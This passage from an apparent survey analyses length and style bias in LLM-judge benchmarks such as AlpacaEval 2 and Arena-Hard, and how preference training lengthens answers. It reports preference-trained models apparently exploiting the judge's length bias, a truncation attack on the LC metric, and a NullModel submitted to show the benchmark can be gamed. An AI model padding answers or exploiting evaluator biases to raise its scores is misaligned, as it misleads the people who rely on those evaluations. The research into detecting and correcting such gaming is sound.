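GPT-4 Turbo's LC win rate ranged from 41.9 per cent when prompted for concise answers to 51.6 per cent when prompted for detailed ones, compared with 22.9 to 64.3 before the correction. Across the six models, the spread of the three scores relative to their average fell from 25 to 10 per cent, but the improvement was uneven. Mixtral's range shrank from 10.9 points to 0.7, while those of GPT-4-0613 and Claude 2.1 remained large, falling only from 13.8 to 12.2 and from 15.2 to 12.1. GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2. Part of the reason is that the correction raised these models' scores overall, and higher scores can vary by more points. Relative to its level, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score varied less after the correction.

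Dubois and colleagues then compared the metric with human votes from Chatbot Arena, using the 38 models that appeared on both leaderboards. Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when their order is identical, was 0.94 for the raw win rate and 0.98 for the LC win rate. A bootstrap test, which repeats the comparison on random resamples of the data, gave a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The improvement is plausible, but 38 models are too few to be sure of it.

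The leaderboard itself changed considerably. These are some of the highest-ranked systems from March 2024:

| System | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0613 | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | +20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 | +10 |
| GPT-4 | 1,365 | 23.6 | 38.1 | +8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | +5 |
| Yi-34B-Chat with PairRM | 2,195 | 31.2 | 28.8 | −8 |
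| Mistral with KTO and PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | −8 |
| Mistral with DPO and PairRM, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | −8 |

GPT-4 Turbo's baseline answers average 2,049 characters, which is long for this leaderboard, so the correction raises most scores. The three systems that fell eight ranks all wrote longer answers than the baseline and used PairRM, a reward model that compares answers. The DPO system wrote 16 answers to each instruction and submitted the one that ranked highest ("best of 16"), so its score doesn't show the effect of DPO alone.

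The KTO system is almost ten points ahead of GPT-4 on raw win rate but more than eight points behind on length-controlled win rate. A survey that relied on raw win rates could have reported that preference optimization had lifted a small open model above GPT-4.

Dubois and colleagues write that the largest falls were among open models with preference training, which fits the hypothesis that such models had exploited the judge's length bias. The falls are consistent with that hypothesis but do not show intent, since preference training can lengthen answers even when developers aren't aiming at a leaderboard. Not every large fall involved preference training. Guanaco-13B, which its developers had trained only on example answers, dropped 12 ranks near the bottom of the table, where a change of half a point was enough to move a model that far.

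### Two simpler corrections and the truncation attack

Others had already proposed simpler ways to correct for length, and Dubois and colleagues tested two of them. One was the length-balanced win rate, which is the average of a model's win rate on instructions where it wrote the longer answer and its win rate on those where it wrote the shorter one. This works well when both groups are large. But if a model wrote the longer answer on 780 instructions and the shorter one on 25, each of the 25 would count about 31 times as much as each of the 780, and a few odd verdicts among the 25 could change the score.

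"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" calculates a length-normalized win rate by dividing the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. It tests several functions and keeps the one that performs best. The result is easy to compute, but it is not a proper win rate, because model A's score against model B and model B's score against model A need not add up to 100.

| Metric | Relative spread across the three prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Points gained by truncation |
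|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |

The last column comes from an attack that Dubois and colleagues devised against their own metric. They cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline answer and about as long. The raw win rate of the resulting set was 3.7 per cent. But because the model loses whenever its answer is short and wins whenever the lengths are equal, a regression without safeguards attributes the losses to length. It therefore predicts many wins at equal length, which gives an LC win rate of 25.9 per cent.

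Dubois and colleagues countered the attack by regularizing the regression with an extra penalty on the length coefficient. With this penalty, the regression attributes as much of a bad result as it can to the model term and only the remainder to length. This reduced the LC win rate in the attack to 12.2 per cent, and they found no noticeable effect on ordinary models. The penalty only partly solves the problem, since the truncated answers still score more than three times their raw win rate. The length-normalized metric is less affected by the attack, but they preferred the LC win rate because it did best on the other two measures and can still be read as a win rate.

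### From 38 different models to two training losses

The comparison with Chatbot Arena did not test whether the LC win rate can distinguish between preference optimization methods, which is what surveys need it to do. The AlpacaEval leaderboard covered models of very different sizes from many developers, with win rates ranging from about 2 per cent to 50 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo. A survey of preference optimization compares, say, DPO with SimPO when each is used to train the same base model on the same data. A metric can rank the leaderboard models nearly correctly and still be useless for comparing those methods.

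The formula for Spearman's correlation makes the problem easy to see. For $n$ models without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks in the two orderings. Imagine that the 38 models consisted of 19 pairs of neighbours, and that the metric put every one of those pairs in the wrong order. Each model would be one rank out, the squared differences would sum to 38, and $\rho$ would be $1 - 228/54{,}834$, or 0.996. So a metric that got all 19 of these close comparisons wrong could correlate with human votes even better than the LC win rate does.

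LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, also distrusted Spearman's correlation. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (April 2024) introduced its Arena-Hard benchmark and a stricter measure of agreement, which uses only pairs of models that the human votes can separate with confidence. A benchmark gets +1 for a pair that it separates in the same order as the votes, −1 for the opposite order and 0 if its confidence intervals overlap. The agreement score is the average over these pairs.

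On 20 leading models, MT-Bench had a Spearman correlation of 0.913 with the human ranking but an agreement score of only 26.1 per cent. The LC win rate had almost the same correlation, 0.908, but a much higher agreement score of 81.2 per cent. Arena-Hard's agreement score was 89.1 per cent. The LC win rate therefore does well on a harder test than its designers used, although its correlation is lower than the 0.98 they found. The narrower choice of models may be one reason, but LMSYS also used different votes, from English conversations only.

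LMSYS then treated each benchmark as a forecaster that gives a probability that one model is better than another, and scored the forecasts against the human ranking with the Brier score, which is lower for better forecasts and penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The LC win rate scored 0.11, compared with 0.09 for MT-Bench and 0.07 for Arena-Hard. It was confidently wrong more often than Arena-Hard, so a model with a clear lead on AlpacaEval 2 is not always better. Even these 20 models differed widely, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama-2-70B-chat and Vicuna-33B.

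Comparisons between training methods can be much closer. Wizwand's *Preference Alignment on AlpacaEval weighted gpt4 turbo 2.0*, a page of published scores, lists results from January 2026 for GANPO, an addition to preference training. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, SimPO had an LC win rate of 48.31 per cent without GANPO and 50.48 with it. On Gemma2-2B the figures were 36.03 and 36.74. The Llama answers averaged 1,836 and 1,834 characters, so length cannot explain the difference between the Llama scores. That difference is also small. If the instruction term is left out, the regression implies that the judge would prefer the GANPO model 52 per cent of the time in a direct comparison.

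Chance alone can produce a lead of 0.7 points. If every verdict were a plain win or loss, a win rate near 50 per cent on 805 instructions would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. The error of a difference is probably smaller than that figure suggests, because the judge gives graded probabilities and both models answer the same instructions. But a lead this small still needs a confidence interval before it can support a ranking, and a second training run might also change the scores.

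*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) compared variants of DPO in a common setup because differences in models and data made the published comparisons hard to interpret. Its own method raised the LC win rate of Llama3-8B-Instruct from 22.92 to 51.66 per cent. Sampling error cannot account for a gain of 29 points, but the judge's agreement with human voters on 38 models does not show that people would share its preference here. Those models differ greatly in ability, which voters and judge models can both recognize. Training one base model with two different losses probably leaves its knowledge much the same, so more of the difference in win rate may come from how the answers are written.

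The verbosity test suggests how much style can still affect a win rate after the length correction. The weights were identical in all three conditions, yet GPT-4 Turbo's LC win rate varied by almost 10 points and Claude 2.1's by 12. Most training losses will change a model's style less than an instruction to be concise does, and the content of the answers also changed across conditions. Even so, an LC lead of three or four points for one loss over another could easily come from style.

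Zhao and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2 to choose the components of their method. For example, they tuned DPO and IPO separately and kept DPO's logistic curve because it scored higher. This is a reasonable way to build a method, but it makes the final score harder to interpret. Researchers who keep the best of many runs tend to keep lucky ones, and Zhao and colleagues used the same 805 instructions both to choose their method and to evaluate it.

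Researchers would need to test the length-controlled (LC) win rate against human votes on models that share a base model and training data and differ only in the loss. If it predicted those votes, surveys could use it for such comparisons with much more confidence.

### Length in the human votes

The human ranking that served as the standard may favour long answers too. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard", partly because its visitors may pay more attention to the surface of an answer than to its accuracy. Four months after their paper, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced "style control", which applies the same idea to votes. It adds style terms to the Bradley-Terry formula behind the ranking, so that the probability of a vote for answer A over answer B becomes

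$$p(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 + c_3 f_3 + c_4 f_4\big)$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' scores. The features $f_1$ to $f_4$ compare the answers' length and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists, and the coefficients $c$ measure how much each difference matters to voters. The new ranking uses only the scores $s$, much as the LC win rate drops the length term.

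Unlike AlpacaEval, LMSYS measures length by dividing the difference between the two answers' lengths by their sum and then normalizing the result. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS also estimates one length coefficient for all models, while AlpacaEval estimates one for each model. A shared coefficient assumes that length helps every model equally, but it can be estimated from differences between models that usually write long answers and models that usually don't.

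Length affected votes far more than formatting did. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two models with equal scores, one unit of the normalized length feature would raise the chance of a vote from 50 to 56 per cent. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists then included some of the effect of length. Any correction that covers only one feature of style is open to the same error.

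With all four features included, GPT-4o-mini dropped from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Dubois and colleagues had compared their metric with the older, uncorrected ranking, so their 0.98 correlation does not show that the LC win rate measures quality independently of length. More likely, the judge's length bias was stronger than the voters', so reducing it brought the two rankings closer together.

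Both corrections also rely on answers that models happened to write, a limitation that no formula can remove. A worked solution to a reasoning problem is longer than a bare result and often more likely to be right. If an answer wins because of its reasoning, a regression may attribute the win to its length, and the correction then removes credit the model earned. LMSYS acknowledged this and proposed randomized trials as a remedy.

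A small experiment with Arena-Hard suggests that the concern is justified. LMSYS told GPT-3.5 Turbo to be "chatty", which lengthened its answers from 328 to 361 tokens but raised its score only from 23.2 to 23.9. Telling it to explain things thoroughly lengthened them to 421 tokens and raised the score to 29.9. The second instruction added about three times as many tokens as the first but about ten times as many points. We can't tell from the scores whether the extra detail was useful or the judge simply favors detail.

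The Arena has kept extending its correction. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji and emotional tone to the list of features. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the site corrected for two more biases in votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests midway. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation had an advantage.

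### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard in 2026

AlpacaEval 2 is still in use, as the GANPO results show, but its leaderboard was last updated on 27 December 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, so it contains no models from 2025 or 2026. The top entry, NullModel, has an LC win rate of 86.46 per cent. Its creators submitted it to demonstrate that the benchmark can be gamed.

Researchers can also no longer get new verdicts from AlpacaEval 2's original judge through OpenAI's standard service, although the baseline answers are still on file. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, among the models shut down on 26 March 2026. The page also lists it under 23 October 2026, but a user in OpenAI's forum thread *Deprecation notice* pointed out that it was already unavailable. AlpacaEval has offered GPT-4.1 as an alternative judge since August 2025. Klu rightly warns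 that scores from GPT-4.1 are not comparable with those on the leaderboard, so researchers who want to compare a new method with SimPO need to have SimPO's answers judged again instead of using its published LC win rate.

The first version of Arena-Hard used the same GPT-4 Turbo judge and has the same problem. Arena-Hard v2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*. It uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges and offers style control for length and formatting. Klu considers it better maintained than AlpacaEval, but OpenAI also plans to shut down GPT-4.1, one of its two judges, on 14 January 2027.

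## What lengthening did to the measured gain from DPO in Tulu 2

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested the same models before and after DPO, which isolates the effect of preference training better than a leaderboard can. The models were from Tulu 2, a family of open chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters introduced in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023). DPO raised their raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 4.7 to 8.3 points and lengthened their answers by 39 to 45 per cent. Against baseline answers of roughly similar length, win rates rose by 3.2 to 7.0 points.

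### Desirability and information mass

The test grew out of a hypothesis about why length raises a win rate at all. Hu and colleagues assume that the quality a judge $e$ sees in an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ has two parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

$D$ is desirability, the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on correctness, consistency, the absence of toxic language and similar qualities, but not on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length.

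They measure information mass as a conditional entropy, using von Neumann's formula $-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$. In work on language models, the $\lambda_i$ are usually the eigenvalues of a matrix built from a model's internal representations of the text, scaled to sum to one. If one eigenvalue dominates, the text has little variety and the entropy is near zero. Four equal eigenvalues give $\log 4$, or 1.39. Repeating a passage adds no variety, so the entropy stays about the same. But an invented fact can raise it as much as a true one.

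The first experiment varied desirability and kept information mass as constant as possible. GPT-4 Turbo, which also served as baseline and judge, wrote answers that were biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail. Another condition repeated its ordinary answer three times in a row. All of these lost to the plain answers, while answers prompted for relevance or sound logic won more than half the time. The tripled answers and those with unrelated detail were longer but no more useful, so crude padding did not raise the win rate. This fits GPT-4's results in the repeated-list test by Zheng and colleagues.

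The second experiment varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers. Concise answers had a win rate of 16.0 per cent and detailed ones 65.8 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for plain ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects verdicts mainly through information mass. This experiment separates the two factors less well than the first, since a concise answer may also leave out a step it needs to be correct, which would lower its desirability too. The formula also remains an assumption. A probability and an entropy have no common unit, and the experiments show that both parts matter but not that adding them is correct.

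### Matching lengths in AdapAlpaca

If length works through information mass, one remedy is to compare answers that are about equally long. Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca, a variant of AlpacaEval 2, to do this:

1. GPT-4 Turbo answers each of the 805 instructions five times, with a different word range each time: 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words.
2. The tested model answers the instruction, and a program counts the words.
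3. The program picks the GPT-4 Turbo answer from the same range as the baseline answer.
4. The judge compares the two answers as in AlpacaEval 2.

The five sets of baseline answers differ a great deal in strength. Hu and colleagues compared each with the original AlpacaEval 2 baseline, whose answers average 364 words:

| Requested words | Average words | Entropy per answer | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
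|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

The number of words grows more than sixfold from the shortest set to the longest, while the entropy grows by only a quarter. The raw win rate peaks at around 700 words, so even this judge does not always favor longer answers.

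AdapAlpaca changes the pairs before judging, so it needs no assumption about how length affects a verdict, unlike the LC regression, which adjusts verdicts afterwards. However, models that write answers of different lengths are compared with different baseline answers, and the result depends on how well GPT-4 Turbo writes to each length. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer into a word range can change its quality.

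They checked both methods against 25 people who work in technology or research and know language models well. Five people rated each batch of about 100 pairs. These are the win rates for GPT-4 Turbo under three prompts, the last of which asked for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical:

| Prompt | People, usual baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, LC | People, matched baseline | Judge, matched baseline |
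|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant, logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

On matched pairs, the judge and people agree to within about one point. The LC win rate differs by 7 to 24 points from people's verdicts with the usual baseline, which Hu and colleagues take as evidence that the regression is unreliable. But those people saw answers of unequal length, while the LC win rate estimates verdicts at equal length. Matched human verdicts are a fairer standard, and against them the gaps shrink to between 2 and 10 points. The regression still does badly in some cases, such as concise answers from Llama 3 70B, where it gave 25.7 per cent, compared with 7.2 per cent from people on matched pairs.

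### The Tulu 2 scores

| Model size | Average words, before and after DPO | AlpacaEval 2, before and after | Gain | AdapAlpaca, before and after | Gain | Share of gain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204, 283 | 3.60, 8.33 | 4.73 | 5.84, 9.04 | 3.20 | 68% |
| 13B | 193, 277 | 4.35, 10.82 | 6.47 | 8.07, 13.17 | 5.10 | 79% |
| 70B | 184, 267 | 7.34, 15.67 | 8.33 | 10.94, 17.90 | 6.96 | 84% |

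Hu and colleagues conclude that DPO improves the models' answers and that length amplifies the measured gain. The table supports this. Matching removes about the same number of points at each model size (1.5, 1.4 and 1.4). The share left is higher for larger models only because they gained more in total, so it isn't evidence that length matters less for them.

The shares in the last column probably overstate how much of DPO's gain remains after controlling for length. All of the models score higher on AdapAlpaca because the baseline answers it compares with short answers are weaker, and at such low win rates the same improvement adds more percentage points against a weaker baseline. The Bradley-Terry scale avoids this problem by converting a win rate $p$ into a difference in reward, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. On that scale, the 7B model gained 0.89 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.47 on AdapAlpaca, so 53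 per cent of the gain remained. The figures for the 13B and 70B models are 56 and 67 per cent. Length would then account for between a third and nearly half of the measured gain, rather than the sixth to a third calculated from percentage points.

Neither estimate is precise, because ranges of 200 words match lengths only coarsely. If DPO lengthens an answer from 210 to 290 words, the baseline answer stays the same and the model keeps any benefit from the extra words, so the matched gain is too large. If DPO lengthens an answer from 190 to 270 words, the answer moves into the next range, where baseline answers are on average 209 words longer and much stronger, so the matched gain is too small. The averages in the table suggest that both errors were common, but don't show which had the larger effect.

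Sampling error is also a problem. For the 7B model, matching removed 1.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.8. That rough estimate treats the four scores as independent and is probably too high. The results for the three model sizes agree, although the models share a training recipe, a judge and a set of instructions. It is reasonably safe to say that length inflated the gain from DPO in Tulu 2 but did not produce all of it.

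### Where the extra length comes from

Preference data usually favours longer answers, but not by much. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that always picking the longer answer would match the recorded preference for 55.7 per cent of pairs in a set of general questions, 59.6 per cent in a set of technical questions and 63.1 per cent in a set of synthetic dialogues. Hu and colleagues found that preferred answers were generally longer in 14 commonly used datasets.

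Reward models trained on such data rely on length much more heavily than those percentages suggest. Singhal and colleagues found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between length and reward within sets of eight answers to the same prompt. The reward model had almost no confidence about most training pairs. When it was confident, it mostly scored the longer answer higher, including in cases it got wrong. Length seems to be an easy pattern to learn from data in which other signs of quality are subtle.

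They then used PPO to train a Llama 7B model with each reward model. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on the general questions, from 203 to 257 on the technical ones and from 59 to 94 in the dialogues. To see how much of the higher reward came from length, they sorted answers by length into 20-token ranges and measured the improvement within each range. Only 2 per cent of the gain remained on the general questions, compared with 53 per cent on the technical ones and 27 per cent in the dialogues.

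DPO has no separate reward model, but its loss can still depend on length. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) splits the term inside the DPO loss into one log-ratio per token:

$$\Delta = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} h_{w,t} - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} h_{l,t}$$

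Here $h_{w,t}$ and $h_{l,t}$ are the log-ratios of token number $t$ in the preferred and dispreferred answers, and $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the numbers of tokens in those answers. Suppose that training has raised the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.05, and that the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the other 100. The sums are 10 and 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\Delta$ is 0.5 and $\sigma(\Delta)$ is 0.62, as if the model had learned to tell the answers apart. Per token, it treats them identically. A long preferred answer also contributes more terms to each training step than a short one.

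*Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, avoids this by dividing each sum by the length of the answer. In the example, both answers would have a reward of 0.05, and $\sigma(\Delta)$ would be 0.5. SimPO also averages over tokens. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, attributes length growth to the data and the loss together, because the DPO gradient pushes the model toward verbosity if preferred answers are systematically longer.

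That explanation does not fully account for why answers doubled in length in Park and colleagues' experiment, where the preferred answers in the training data were only slightly longer. They looked for the cause in the implicit reward, the $\beta$-weighted log-ratio in the DPO loss. This reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46 per cent of its variance on the model's own new answers. They infer that a bias too weak to notice in the data grows once the model writes answers unlike those it trained on.

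Part of the correlation between length and implicit reward arises because the reward is a sum over tokens. On average, a model gives its own answers a higher probability than the reference model does, so each additional token tends to increase the sum. Longer answers would therefore tend to have a higher implicit reward even if training had taught the model nothing about length.

Park and colleagues' length penalty, R-DPO, showed that much of the growth was unnecessary, because it made answers much shorter without a significant change in win rates judged by GPT-4. With a smaller $\beta$, R-DPO gave answers about as long as standard DPO's, and its win rate was higher by close to 20 per cent on dialogues and 15 per cent on summaries. Within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data), standard DPO had almost doubled the length of the dialogue answers and reached its best win rate.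 R-DPO kept improving for two epochs and ended with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that standard DPO quickly exploits the judge's length bias and then fails to learn subtler features. They tested this on one 2.8-billion-parameter model, with 256 answers per setting.

Removing the bias at its source has proved harder. Singhal and colleagues balanced their data so that longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often. On technical questions, answers shrank to 148 tokens and beat those of standard PPO 57 per cent of the time. On general questions, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6 per cent, hardly better than chance, and in the dialogues it still favoured length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several recent reward models trained to have no length bias now scored long answers too low.

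### Length as a part of quality

Hu and colleagues define quality so that a more informative answer is better, other things being equal. Matching lengths removes much of that advantage along with the padding, so AdapAlpaca measures something narrower than quality as they define it. This raises the question of whether length is a confound at all.

Their human ratings give some reason to doubt it. The raters rewarded detail as strongly as the judge did. With the usual baseline, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate rose by 51 points among people and 50 with the judge when the prompt changed from concise to detailed. The regression also seems to have removed an improvement that people could see. For the prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers, the LC win rate was 49.4 per cent, which implies no improvement over plain answers, yet people preferred those answers 58.9 per cent of the time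 even when the baseline was about as long.

An experiment by Singhal and colleagues, which others often cite against RLHF, also partly supports this side. They replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. The resulting models had win rates of 56, 59 and 64 per cent against the pre-PPO model on the three datasets, compared with 58, 58 and 63 per cent for ordinary PPO. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites this as a precedent for apparent gains in quality that are mostly gains in length.

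The other results don't fit that reading so well. On the general questions, the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent of the time. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the untrained model, those answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48 per cent of the time. In the dialogues, training on length without the KL penalty gave answers of 163 tokens and a win rate of 51 per cent, compared with 98 tokens and 64 per cent with the penalty. If the judge had simply rewarded length, the longer answers should have won more often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevented repetitive text, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach its target length.

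The argument for correcting for length is that models can easily pad their answers, so training can add padding whenever a judge or reward model favours length. Longer answers may be better on average when people write naturally, but that need not remain true once training selects for length. Human approval doesn't guarantee that an answer is better either, since a rater comparing a hundred pairs doesn't have to act on any of the answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively associated with the safety-critical parts of a separate rubric.

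In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of an answer to a medical question was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, within the same question and judge. But the longer answer may well be more complete, so more correlations between length and verdicts will not settle whether judges favor length itself.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) separated the two explanations with two sets of constructed pairs. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. In another 25 pairs, one answer was a truncated copy of the other, and each of the five judges preferred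 the complete one in at least 88 per cent of cases.

A judge that always chose the longer answer would pass the truncation test perfectly, so passing it means little for Llama and Gemini. The two tests together are informative for GPT-4o and Claude, which rewarded completeness without rewarding expansion. The exact scores are uncertain because there were so few pairs, but length bias clearly varies between judge models, so a correction fitted to GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts may not suit another judge.

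*AudioJudge* (2025) took another approach, using pairs of spoken answers that people rated as equally good, and found that all the judge models preferred the longer one. The judges' ranking of the tested models still had a correlation above 0.9 with the human ranking, because ties made up only about a fifth of the data and the bias didn't favor any particular model. In a comparison before and after DPO, the bias would usually favor the trained model, because its answers are usually longer.

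Rewriting real answers would be closer to the problem than constructing pairs, but a rewrite tends to change more than an answer's length. *RATE* (2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. In one of its examples, a text that began with a vowel had a reward of −7.6, and a rewrite that began with a consonant had −5.6. But the rewrite had also corrected typos, and when it was rewritten again to begin with a vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites cancels the side effects of rewriting, and the same method could be used for length.

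An editor could cut repetition and irrelevant detail from the Tulu 2 models' post-DPO answers, and fact-checkers could count the correct and useful points in each version. If the edited answers kept all of those points but won less often, even after a second rewrite had ruled out side effects of the editing, then padding would have raised the original win rate. If the editor could not cut the answers to their pre-DPO length without losing useful points, the extra length would be part of what DPO improved.

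## Confounds that a length correction leaves in place

Two answers of equal length can still differ in tone, formatting and how much they resemble the judge model's own writing. AlpacaEval's regression has no separate terms for these differences, so they can affect the length-controlled (LC) win rate. They change a ranking of training methods only if they help some methods more than others.

Suppose that, on the Bradley-Terry scale, a judge's score for method $m$ is the quality of its answers, $q_m$, plus a bias in its favour, $b_m$. If method A is better than method B, the judge puts them in the wrong order only when

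$$b_B - b_A > q_A - q_B$$

Suppose A's answers are exactly as good as the baseline answers and B's are slightly worse, with $q_A = 0$ and $q_B = -0.1$. An unbiased judge would give them win rates of 50 and 47.5 per cent. A bias of 0.3 towards both raises these to 57 and 55 per cent but leaves A ahead. If the bias is 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, the win rates are 57 and 60 per cent, and B ranks higher despite being worse. The closer two methods are in quality, the smaller the difference in bias needed to reverse their ranking.

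### Style against correctness and safety

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) changed the Arena-Hard prompt so that the judge had to compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. The revised prompt did not rank the five criteria, and it included instructions not to favour long answers or answers written like the judge's own. Most of the tested models were versions of Llama 3 8B with different post-training.

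Across these models, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.963 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness, 0.727 with safety and 0.114 with conciseness. These are averages over four judges, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The correlation for correctness is also high, and a judge that rates an answer highly overall may rate it highly on every criterion. A factor analysis of 12,000 GPT-4o judgements suggests this happens, since correctness, completeness and style all loaded at about 0.8 on the same factor. If the judge barely separates style from correctness, the correlations can't show which of them decides the verdict.

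A second experiment tested this more directly by altering the highest-scoring model's answers. In one condition, the researchers changed one important fact in each answer by hand. In the others, GPT-4o mini, which was also the judge, rewrote the answers under instructions not to change the facts.

| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
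| As concise as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and rude | 96% |

A model that scored 40 with its original answers would score about 35 if every answer contained an error, and less than 2 if every answer had a rude tone. Length is unlikely to explain the drop for rudeness, because Feuer and colleagues' example of a sarcastic answer is about as long as the original.

But the sarcastic rewrite changed more of the text than the error did. In the paper's example, the error reverses one line of advice in a long plan for a chatbot, while the sarcasm runs throughout. GPT-4o mini was also instructed to try to annoy the reader in the sarcastic rewrite, and human raters might have marked the result down just as much. The experiment does show that a judge can deduct very little for a serious error. It also shows that not every embellishment helps, since adding references cut the score by nearly half.

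In the extreme case, researchers have obtained high scores on such benchmarks with answers that contained nothing relevant to the questions.

To see how judge scores relate to correctness and safety, Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing tests with right answers into a benchmark called SOS-Bench. They then trained three supervised fine-tuned models with DPO on UltraFeedback preference data. Judge scores on Arena-Hard rose by 4.6, 8.1 and 22.8 points. World knowledge fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points in all three models, and instruction following changed by between −2.0 and +1.9. Safety improved by less than a point in two models and by 5.0 in the third, so higher judge scores sometimes accompanied a real gain.

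They also trained one of the three models with five different methods:

| Method | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 4.4 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 |
| IPO | 15.7 | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 |
| R-DPO | 13.6 | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 |

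The five methods rank in the same order on world knowledge and instruction following, and the judge's order is almost the reverse (Spearman's correlation is −0.9). Only 5 of the 120 possible orders are at least this close to a full reversal, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. Safety does not fit the pattern, because IPO comes first on both safety and Arena-Hard.

Many of the individual differences are too small to trust. For similar models, Feuer and colleagues give margins of error of about 0.5 points for world knowledge and 3.5 for instruction following. They also report two Arena-Hard scores, 4.4 and 9.2, for the model without preference training.

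Style bias could produce a table like this one, because each loss changes a model's writing differently and the judge may score some of the resulting styles higher. But the Arena-Hard scores here have no length correction, so length may account for part of the reversal. A method can also improve a chatbot's explanations without adding to its knowledge.

Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard, which uses a judge model, had correlations of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with right answers. Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, had correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. These figures suggest that the judge disagrees with such tests more than human voters do, though eight models is a small sample.

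### A labeller and a judge from the same family

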